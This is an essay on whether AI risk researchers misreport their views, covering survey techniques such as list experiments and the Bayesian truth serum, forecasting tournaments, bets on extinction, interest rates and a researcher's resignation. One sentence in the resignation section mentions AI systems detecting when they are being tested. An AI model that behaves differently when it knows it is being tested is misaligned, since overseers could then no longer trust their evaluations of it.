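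Someone at a safety nonprofit who doubts the danger of AI risks social awkwardness and perhaps a grant. A Russian or Chinese citizen who criticises the government to a survey interviewer risks much more, so it would be surprising if AI researchers misreported their views more than those citizens do. If 30% of a group privately doubt the danger, a plausible guess is that 20% to 30% of the group would say so in an ordinary anonymous survey. The same guess would apply to engineers at AI companies who are privately worried. It is only a guess, because none of the 264 experiments was about AI, and most surveyed the general public rather than professionals who know one another.

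### Too few people to hide among

A bias of that size is too small for these methods to detect in a field with about 1,100 full-time workers. In a list experiment with 150 people in each group, where the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/150 + 1/150), or 0.115. The 95% margin is about 23 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% doubters would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 53%. If every full-time worker in the field took part, the margin would still be about 12 points.

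Researchers can halve the variance with a double list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement appears on one of them, chosen at random. The table compares the methods for a true share of 30%, using the same assumptions as above.

| Method | 95% margin with 300 people | People needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct anonymous question | 5 points | about 320 |
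| Randomised response, three in four direct | 11 points | about 1,500 |
| Double list experiment | 16 points | about 3,100 |
| Single list experiment | 23 points | about 6,100 |

A direct question gives a precise estimate that may be biased. The other methods should avoid that bias if people follow the instructions, but their estimates are noisier. Blair and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 respondents, misreporting has to exceed 5.6 percentage points before a list experiment is likely to be more accurate than a direct question. By the same formula, the threshold with 300 respondents is about 10 points, which is more than the typical bias in their review. An organiser who wants the best estimate of what AI safety researchers think should therefore ask them directly and put the effort into making the anonymity credible.

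The 2023 AI Impacts survey of the wider AI profession had 2,778 respondents. A double list experiment on that many people would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. It could have tested whether researchers at companies hide their worries, although splitting the sample by employer would widen the margin.

### Paying for surprising answers

Randomised response and list experiments make honesty safer. The Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT professor Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, is supposed to make it profitable. It is a way of scoring survey answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

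score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is positive when an answer is more common than predicted and negative when it is less common. Suppose researchers are asked whether they are concerned about an AI catastrophe, and everyone predicts that 70% will say yes, but 40% do. A yes then scores ln(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, and a no scores ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69. The full version also scores each person on how accurately they predicted the answers.

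This should reward honesty because people treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's, so those who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do. Suppose concerned researchers expect 80% of their colleagues to be concerned, while unconcerned ones expect 50%. Lena, an unconcerned researcher, thinks half of her colleagues share her view and knows that the concerned half will predict that only 20% do. She therefore expects unconcern to be more common than the average prediction. By her estimates, an honest answer will score +0.46 and a false one −0.24. A concerned colleague reasoning the same way expects +0.09 for honesty and −0.18 for lying.

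If two respondents honestly give different answers, one of them will be wrong about the group and score badly despite telling the truth. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to an exam. Two students who reach different answers can't both be right, but each does best by writing down the answer she believes.

The proof that the method rewards honesty depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about the population and update them by Bayes' rule, so that people who give the same answer also make the same predictions. The sample must be large enough that no single reply matters. Each respondent must also expect the others to be honest, because other patterns of answering can also be stable. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions, and that the predictions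 of like-minded people vary considerably.

In AI safety, some respondents may also know in advance which answer is likely to be surprisingly common. AE Studio's report found that alignment researchers overestimate how many of their colleagues expect artificial general intelligence within five years. If the next survey used the truth serum and most colleagues hadn't read the report, a researcher who had could collect the bonus by answering "more than five years away" whatever she believed. The method works best when no respondent knows how badly the group misjudges itself, but that misjudgement is one of the main things a survey of this field would be meant to measure.

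### Does the truth serum work?

Weaver and Prelec tested a formula for scoring honesty by giving 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asking which ones they recognised. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented term was mistaken or lying, so the researchers could count false answers, which is rarely possible. Some participants were told that the formula would score their honesty and that the top third would get $25 each. They claimed to recognise fewer invented terms than the others, even when they were also offered ten cents for every term they said they recognised. They also spent about a minute longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more care.

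The temptation was small, since claiming to know all 24 invented terms would have earned $2.40. A chance of winning $25 would not persuade a researcher to risk a $300,000 job, so the serum can supplement anonymity but not replace it.

In 2012 Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein used the serum to ask professionals about conduct they had reason to hide. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 answered anonymously which of ten questionable research practices they had ever used. The researchers couldn't pay anonymous people for their scores, so they gave money to a charity that each respondent chose. They told one group that the size of the gift would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the serum, and told the other only that there would be a gift.

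| Practice | Admitted in the ordinary survey | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The serum seemed to have the largest effect on admissions of the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend, where people had the best reason to lie. But only the differences for stopping early and for unexpected findings were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten practices. Almost everyone admitted to at least one practice, 94.0% with the serum and 91.4% without it. Few respondents can have worked out the formula, so they may have been reacting to being told that a lie would cost their charity money.

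Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, ran a stricter test on opinions, fixing their methods and criteria in advance. They asked 706 people in Britain how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture, free choice and the nature of truth. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the serum changed the answers to four of the seven. This time the serum made no significant difference to the answers to any of them. The closest result had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007, so Schoenegger and Verheyen counted it as a failure. The study had too few participants to rule out small effects.

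People have little reason to lie to a stranger about the nature of truth, so the truth serum may have had no lies to correct. That would reconcile the result with the psychologists' confessions, but it wouldn't explain the earlier positive study. AI risk falls between the two cases. An estimate of the risk is an opinion, like the seven statements, but some people have a career at stake in what they say about it.

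The two studies also differ in size, which matters because the method's mathematics relies on large samples. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues pointed out in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that earlier tests had been small, and ran much bigger ones online. Researchers studying AI safety can't run tests that large because the field is too small.

### Has anyone tried this on AI researchers?

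No published study seems to have applied *Bayesian Truth Serum* scoring to AI researchers. MIT's page on the method lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. Several surveys have collected the predictions that the scoring requires, but they did not apply it.

The most thorough was *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published in the field, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements on controversial subjects, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree. About 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

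Respondents often mispredicted their colleagues' views. They greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, and greatly underestimated how many wanted to learn more from neighbouring disciplines. Michael and colleagues warn that such errors can lead a young researcher to avoid a subject she thinks is important because she assumes that nobody else values it. But each respondent earned a $10 donation to charity whatever they answered, so nobody had a financial reason to be more honest. Respondents also didn't have to answer the same questions in public, so the survey can't show whether they told colleagues something different from what they wrote on the form.

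In *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, Bensinger published his survey questions about six days before the results and invited readers to guess the answers. This was looser than the Bayesian truth serum, which requires predictions from the respondents themselves. His survey also had 44 respondents, which would have been very few for that method.

### A study the field could run

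The earlier section on conformity suggested asking a random half of AI safety researchers for their estimates under their own names. That would be difficult because detecting a shift like the one Braghieri found among students would take about 270 people in each half. A study can use fewer people if it asks each of them twice.

In the first round, everyone gives an anonymous estimate. A month later they answer the same question again, but a random half learn beforehand that their names and new answers will go to everyone who took part. The organisers then compare how much people's answers changed in each half. Measuring each person's change removes the lasting differences between people, which account for most of the variation in estimates. If people's two private answers would correlate at 0.8, about 110 people in each half would be enough, or 220 altogether, which is not quite double the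 number who answered AE Studio's survey. Safety nonprofits and AI companies would each need their own 220, so that opposite shifts don't cancel out. Paying all 440 people $100 each would cost $44,000.

The question should name one event and one date, such as human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control caused by AI before 2100. Respondents could choose among five ranges, from "below 1%" to "above 50%". On the next page, they would predict how many of every hundred colleagues had chosen each range. The predictions should come second because Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence that people answer differently when they make predictions alongside their own answers.

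Surveys could also borrow a question from the survey of psychologists, who estimated what share of the people guilty of each practice would admit it. Respondents would estimate what share of colleagues who privately put the risk below 1% would say so under their own names. If they estimate 40%, and 12% publicly put the risk below 1%, the implied share who hold that view is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. This is a rough check because it depends on guesses about other people's candour, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal a hidden belief.

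The truth serum and the list experiment are probably not worth including, because there are so few people to divide up. Randomised response might be worth offering to people who refuse to give even an anonymous estimate.

The two rounds create a problem of trust, because somebody has to connect each person's named answer to their anonymous one to measure how it changed. An outside statistician could hold the key, compute the group averages and then destroy it, but some respondents won't believe that. They will give their public answer both times, and the study will find less misreporting than there is. Requiring consent also leads the study to underestimate misreporting, because the organisers can only enrol people who accept that their names may be revealed, and those with the most to hide will decline. The organisers should ask everyone who declines for a single anonymous estimate, and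 report how these estimates differ from those of the participants.

If the named answers moved towards the prevailing view at people's workplaces, that would be direct evidence of preference falsification, and the size of the shift would show how far to discount what researchers say in public. If they didn't move but the predictions were badly wrong, people would be misjudging one another's views without misreporting their own.

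If answers did not change between rounds and the predictions were accurate, that would rule out much less than defenders of the field might hope. Owen, Petra and Ravi, the invented researchers from the first section, would give the same answers in both rounds, and Petra's classmate in protein design would not be on the survey's mailing list. Randomised response, list experiments and the truth serum would also miss motivated belief, selection and deference, because these methods only help people report what they already believe.

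Surveys could reveal some of the deference by asking respondents to give, as Muehlhauser did, one estimate based only on their own reasoning and another that takes account of other people's views. If the first estimates were much more spread out than the second, or if many people left the first one blank, outsiders would know that the field's agreement is based on fewer independent judgements than there are people in the field.

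## Do forecasts, bets and costly acts show what experts believe?

An anonymous survey can make it safe to answer honestly, but it gives people little reason to do so because a false answer carries no penalty. Economists often prefer to observe what people do when an insincere answer would cost them money. A researcher who says the risk is 25% probably believes it if she would also bet her own savings on that number.

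### Why no prize can pay out on extinction

Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster her best expected score when she states the probability she believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

Suppose Tessa thinks there is a 20% chance that a government will block the release of an AI model next year. If she says 20%, she scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 50% to sound more alarmed, she scores 0.25 either way. In general, someone who believes p but says f expects to add (f − p)² to her score.

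The expected penalty for misreporting a belief is the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities, so it is very small when both are low. If the organiser deducts $1,000 for each point of Brier score, Tessa expects to lose $90 by saying 50% when she believes 20%, but only $6.40 by saying 10% when she believes 2%. Many disputed estimates of AI risk are in that lower range. Even if someone could score them, the prize would do little to stop a forecaster from exaggerating if their employer preferred the higher number.

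If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score forecasts of extinction or pay the forecasters. A prize for accurate forecasts would be worse than no prize, because forecasters could collect it only if humanity survived. The best-scoring forecast would then be 0%, so someone who believed the risk was 30% would maximise her winnings by saying zero. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. To address this problem, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

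### Paying people to predict each other

The main method of this kind is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers split forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully have to do the same.

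In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does serious modelling, and believe that serious modelling leads everyone to the same figure, they have to do it too if they want to win.

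Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring against the outcome. Both groups did equally well, and both beat a third group that had no incentive to be accurate.

Reciprocal scoring is harder to use for AI risk than for those questions. It rewards forecasters for agreeing with another group, whereas the truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people expect. A forecaster who puts the risk at 2% but thinks the other group will say 10% can expect to score best by predicting 10%. Karger and colleagues accept that people may misreport if they think the other forecasters are biased. They propose recruiting forecasters with records good enough that they all trust each other's judgement, but nobody has such a record on extinction.

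The method also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues address this by using large teams. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But a researcher who has watched an unreleased model misbehave may think that each of them has only a 1% chance of knowing about it. In that case, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 knows, and she does better by leaving it out of her prediction, even though outsiders would very much like to know about it.

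### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams. They could win prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and the 30 or so AI experts:

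| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

Extinction here meant a human population below 5,000. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. After months of argument, few participants had changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

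The experts' estimate for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most superforecasters don't earn a living from AI risk, so the gap could reflect exaggeration by the experts, but the scoring didn't test this. For dates after 2030, participants were scored on their predictions of what the experts and superforecasters would say, not on their own forecasts, so an expert could exaggerate her own forecast without lowering her score. The medians are best read as answers to an unusually careful survey of people who had spent months on the questions.

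Within both groups, participants who predicted the others well tended to see less danger. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events, that would favour the lower numbers. But Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

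By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. So the superforecasters had no advantage on these questions, although their record elsewhere was the best reason to trust their estimate over the experts'.

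Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across four such questions, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One wouldn't expect the experts' forecasts to be too low if they were talking the technology up. But participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it doesn't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the true risk.

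In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high under this shared assumption, so the two groups disagreed mostly about what such AI would do.

The tournament's results therefore give little support to the claim that experts exaggerate the risk, but they don't refute it. The experts had signed up for a tournament about existential risk, and if worried experts were more likely to do so, that could have raised the median without anyone misreporting. The format of the question may matter more than any prize. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median answer was 5% among people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.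 Among those asked to answer in the form "one in so many", next to examples such as being struck by lightning, it was one in 15 million.

### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. The ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. If AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. When the question didn't specify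 a future, the median for 2100 was 5%.

Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given system would be can still put P(doom) at 2% and 10% because one expects faster progress. A listener who hears only those numbers might suspect the expert who said 10% of exaggerating.

The panel also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. If professional interests were inflating the experts' estimates, those estimates would probably be higher on average than the superforecasters'. Perhaps these interests affect only beliefs about extinction, where no outcome would embarrass a forecaster.

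The superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. The panel was asked twice how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in about nine months, experts who answered both times went from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved because the superforecasters, who have less at stake professionally, raised their answers about twice as much as the experts did. But the scale counts change for better or worse, so a higher answer doesn't by itself show more concern about risk.

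A tenth wave asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year increase in life expectancy if progress is rapid. The experts who see a one in ten chance of mass death in that future also expect large benefits from it, so their forecasts don't simply support either side.

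### When a forecast of votes became a probability

In the panel's first wave, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average they predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The institute's 2025 report wrongly described this as experts seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the figure was widely quoted.

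A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%. She thinks 90% of her colleagues would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't. Her best prediction of the vote for "rapid" is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%, almost three times the probability she believes. Some panellists probably misread the question and gave their own probability, so the published average can't be converted back into the probabilities they believed.

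Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The institute had asked about votes because anyone can count them and score the predictions, whereas people may still be arguing in 2030 about which description came true. But to reward accuracy, the organisers had asked the experts about each other, when most readers wanted to know what the experts themselves thought. The ninth wave asked directly for probabilities of catastrophe, so its figures don't have this problem, but nobody can score the answers about 2100 in time to reward anyone for them.

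### Forecasters without a career

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts by AI models, which have no jobs or professional reputations to protect. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100. A catastrophe again means the deaths of at least 10% of humanity. The human experts had given 2% and 5%.

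AI companies trained the models, largely on text by the people whose sincerity is in question, so the models may be borrowing their estimates, much as Ravi did, rather than giving a neutral second opinion. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds. The four models also didn't agree closely, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

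### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction could not collect their winnings afterwards, so the other side has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

Money that doubles in 13 years returns about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal was worthwhile for him only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 35%. If he would have had to pay 6%, the bet was a cheap loan that he could have taken without any fear of AI. He also joked that he was trying to use Caplan's long winning record at bets to save the world, and with $100 at stake, the joke may have been reason enough to bet.

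The same calculation works for any estimate. At 4% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,480 in ten years. A person who expects to survive with probability 1 − p should be willing to promise up to $1,480 / (1 − p), since she has to pay only if she survives.

| Chance of doom within ten years | Most she should promise for $1,000 now | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,495 | 4.1% |
| 5% | $1,558 | 4.5% |
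| 25% | $1,974 | 7.0% |
| 50% | $2,960 | 11.5% |
| 90% | $14,802 | 30.9% |

Such a bet could expose someone who claims 90% and believes 1%. It is nearly useless for telling 5% from 1%, because the interest rates they imply differ by less than half a percentage point. The difference between 1% and 25% is still under three points, which ordinary borrowing costs can easily outweigh. A person whose bank charges 12% for a personal loan should be glad to borrow at 7% whatever she thinks of AI. And if there is a 3% chance each year that the borrower dies of something else, goes bankrupt or refuses to pay, a sceptic who lends at 7% will on average earn less than a savings account would pay.

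Refusing the bet doesn't show that a person is insincere either. Suppose she believes there is a 25% chance that humanity won't survive, accepts the $1,000 and puts it in the bank. If humanity survives, her $1,000 has grown to $1,480 but she owes $1,974, so she is $494 poorer. If it doesn't, the money is worthless to her. She gains only if she spends the money before the end on something she wants, and a well-paid researcher may already have everything she wants that $1,000 can buy.

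People with no reason to lie also answer honestly without having to bet on their answers. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had participants trade on geopolitical events and also say how likely they thought each event was. When combined in the right way, the stated beliefs predicted events at least as well as the market prices. Nobody's job depended on those events, though, so the result is better evidence about bystanders than about the staff of a safety institute or an AI company.

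### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied the logic of the Caplan bet to the whole economy, in one of the two essays that won first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. If people expected AI to kill them, they would see less point in saving. If they expected it to make them rich, they would also save less, because they could rely on the riches to come. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more to attract money, so interest rates would rise. A standard formula says roughly how much:

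r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the interest rate above inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the chance of extinction each year, g is the growth people expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ and g at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, r is 2%. A 25% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.8% a year, so if all savers expected that, r should be nearly 5%. If they instead expected AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, r should be 11%.

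When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay in January 2023, long-term US government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years, and that anyone who did could profit by betting against long-term bonds.

Critics replied that this profit depends on other investors changing their minds in time. A trader who sells long-term bonds because she expects extinction in 2035 gains if fear of extinction makes other investors sell in 2034. If they never do, she loses money for years and never profits, even if she is right, so traders lack the usual incentive to correct prices. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which lowers interest rates. A rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret, since companies borrowing heavily to build data centres would raise them even if nobody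 feared extinction.

Interest rates can only be evidence of what investors believe. For those who trust markets, they are a reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the world, but they don't show whether a researcher who disagrees with the market is sincere. To test that, we would have to look at what she does with her own money or her job.

### The resignation that 100 million people saw

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

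The sacrifice is evidence against the suspicion, raised in Ng's letter and again in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that companies talk of danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Someone who wanted to raise Anthropic's share price would have waited two months. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already in hand. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so he can't have been trying to help it.

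Coxon did gain attention. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning while promising a bill to pause AI development. Such attention can lead to a book, donations or a job, and Harford lists grabbing attention and building a reputation among the ordinary reasons people make forecasts. But although Coxon was certain to lose the shares, he couldn't have counted on the attention, because most resignation posts get very little.

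His departure fits other explanations that don't involve vanity. He might have disliked the job, or felt unable to take part in something he considered wrong even if the risk was small. Someone can resign over a 5% chance of killing everyone as reasonably as over a 50% chance, so we can't infer his estimate from his resignation. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he worried about where the pressure to race would lead. So his inside knowledge was mostly of how fast the systems were improving, how often they detected that they were being tested, and what his colleagues said.

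Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this was not a marketing stunt. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. Harford quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Hubinger risked little by saying that the danger is real, because Anthropic's chief executive says similar things. His admission about the missing plan is better evidence of what he believes, because it is unwelcome to an employer preparing to sell shares.

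### Quitting, staying and saving

Staying at an AI company is only weak evidence that a researcher doesn't fear extinction from AI, though critics sometimes ask why people who do fear it go on working for the companies they think may cause it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a given year 2% of the worried researchers at AI companies quit publicly over safety, and that 0.2% of the unworried do the same for other reasons, such as a quarrel with a manager. The worried are then 10 times as likely as the unworried to resign publicly, which makes a resignation evidence of sincere worry. If the prospect of fame tempts another 0.4% of the unworried, the ratio falls to about 3. But 98% of the worried and 99.8% of the unworried stay, so the unworried are only 1.02 times as likely to stay. Many of those who stay may think they can make the systems safer from inside, and some of them may be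 right.

An act is better evidence of belief when the person couldn't expect an audience. Before OpenAI's exit terms became public, Kokotajlo refused to sign them and risked losing his shares in the company. Hinton gave up less when he left Google because he was already 75. Schlesinger's family trip to the nuclear test site is weaker evidence because he announced it to reporters who were there to be reassured.

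Saving for retirement is a private decision, but choosing not to save doesn't show whether someone is pessimistic or enthusiastic about AI. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he puts no money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on such savings, if people were still here. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich also has little reason to save.

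Moderate worry about AI should have little effect on how much a person saves. In a simple textbook model, a person divides her income between her working life and an equally long retirement, with no interest. If she is certain to reach retirement, she saves 50%. If there is a 25% chance that AI kills her first, she saves 43%, and if the chance is 90%, she saves 9%. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% and still pays into a pension is therefore behaving consistently. So is one who takes out a 30-year mortgage, since she gets the money now and repays it only if the world survives. Savings records could show whether people who claim to be nearly certain of doom live as if they believed it, but most of the experts whose sincerity is in dispute don't claim to be that certain.

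## How much should incentives lower trust in a warning?

Few listeners learn what an expert has bet or saved. They are more likely to learn that the person giving a warning runs a safety nonprofit, or that the person disputing it owns shares in an AI company. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how people who don't know enough to judge a subject themselves can reasonably respond when two experts disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence they might have. The table adds a difficulty with using each one when the subject is human extinction.

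| Evidence | What the listener looks for | Difficulty with AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Who answers the other's points, and who leaves them standing | Practised debaters can do this when they are wrong |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | Many may have borrowed their view from the same few people |
| Appraisals | Degrees, prizes and posts that other experts have awarded | The credentials are for building AI or studying it, not for predicting catastrophes |
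| Interests and biases | Who gains from being believed | People on both sides gain |
| Track record | Earlier answers that anyone can now check | Nobody would be left to check the answer |

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers nearly the same list as a set of questions to ask.

According to Goldman, if a listener has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the other more. Disputes about AI rarely meet these strict conditions, because nonprofit directors and shareholders both have something to gain.

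He illustrates the effect an interest can have with a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader learns very little when a company-sponsored report doesn't reach an unfavourable conclusion, because 95% of them didn't. But the gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result, since the companies may have paid mostly for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

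Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was more serious, because a second opinion from the same field won't reveal it. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Critics suspect AI safety researchers of this, and one could equally suspect engineers who need investors to believe their systems are under control.

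### Can a motive show that a warning is false?

Suppose some speakers would give a warning whatever they believed, because they are rewarded for it. The rest behave like the researchers in the first section who had no incentive, so 90% of the concerned and 10% of the unconcerned voice concern. If nobody speaks for the reward, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 as evidence that the speaker is concerned. The ratio falls to 4.8 if 10% of speakers speak for the reward, and to 1.7 if half do. If all of them do, the ratio is 1, and a warning should not change the listener's estimate of whether the speaker is concerned.

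Because the ratio never falls below 1, a motive can make a warning uninformative but can't make the warning evidence that there is no danger. Someone who argues "she is paid to say it, so it isn't true" is treating her salary as evidence about how AI systems behave.

A motivated speaker can still lower a listener's confidence in a claim by arguing for it badly. If a nonprofit has spent ten years and $50 million looking for the best case for alarm, and the case it publishes is weak, the listener may reasonably suspect there isn't a better one. The same goes for an AI company that publishes a weak case that the risk is low.

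A speaker with nothing to gain can still be unreliable. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

### When the listener can check the argument

A listener who can check an argument herself has much less need to know who is making it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both give full technical arguments that are equally good and have references that check out, the geologist is at best slightly more credible.

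Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely, but only because the sprinkler might be on. Once you know the sprinkler is on, the time of day tells you nothing more about the pavement. In the same way, true claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who knows the whole argument therefore learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

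P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

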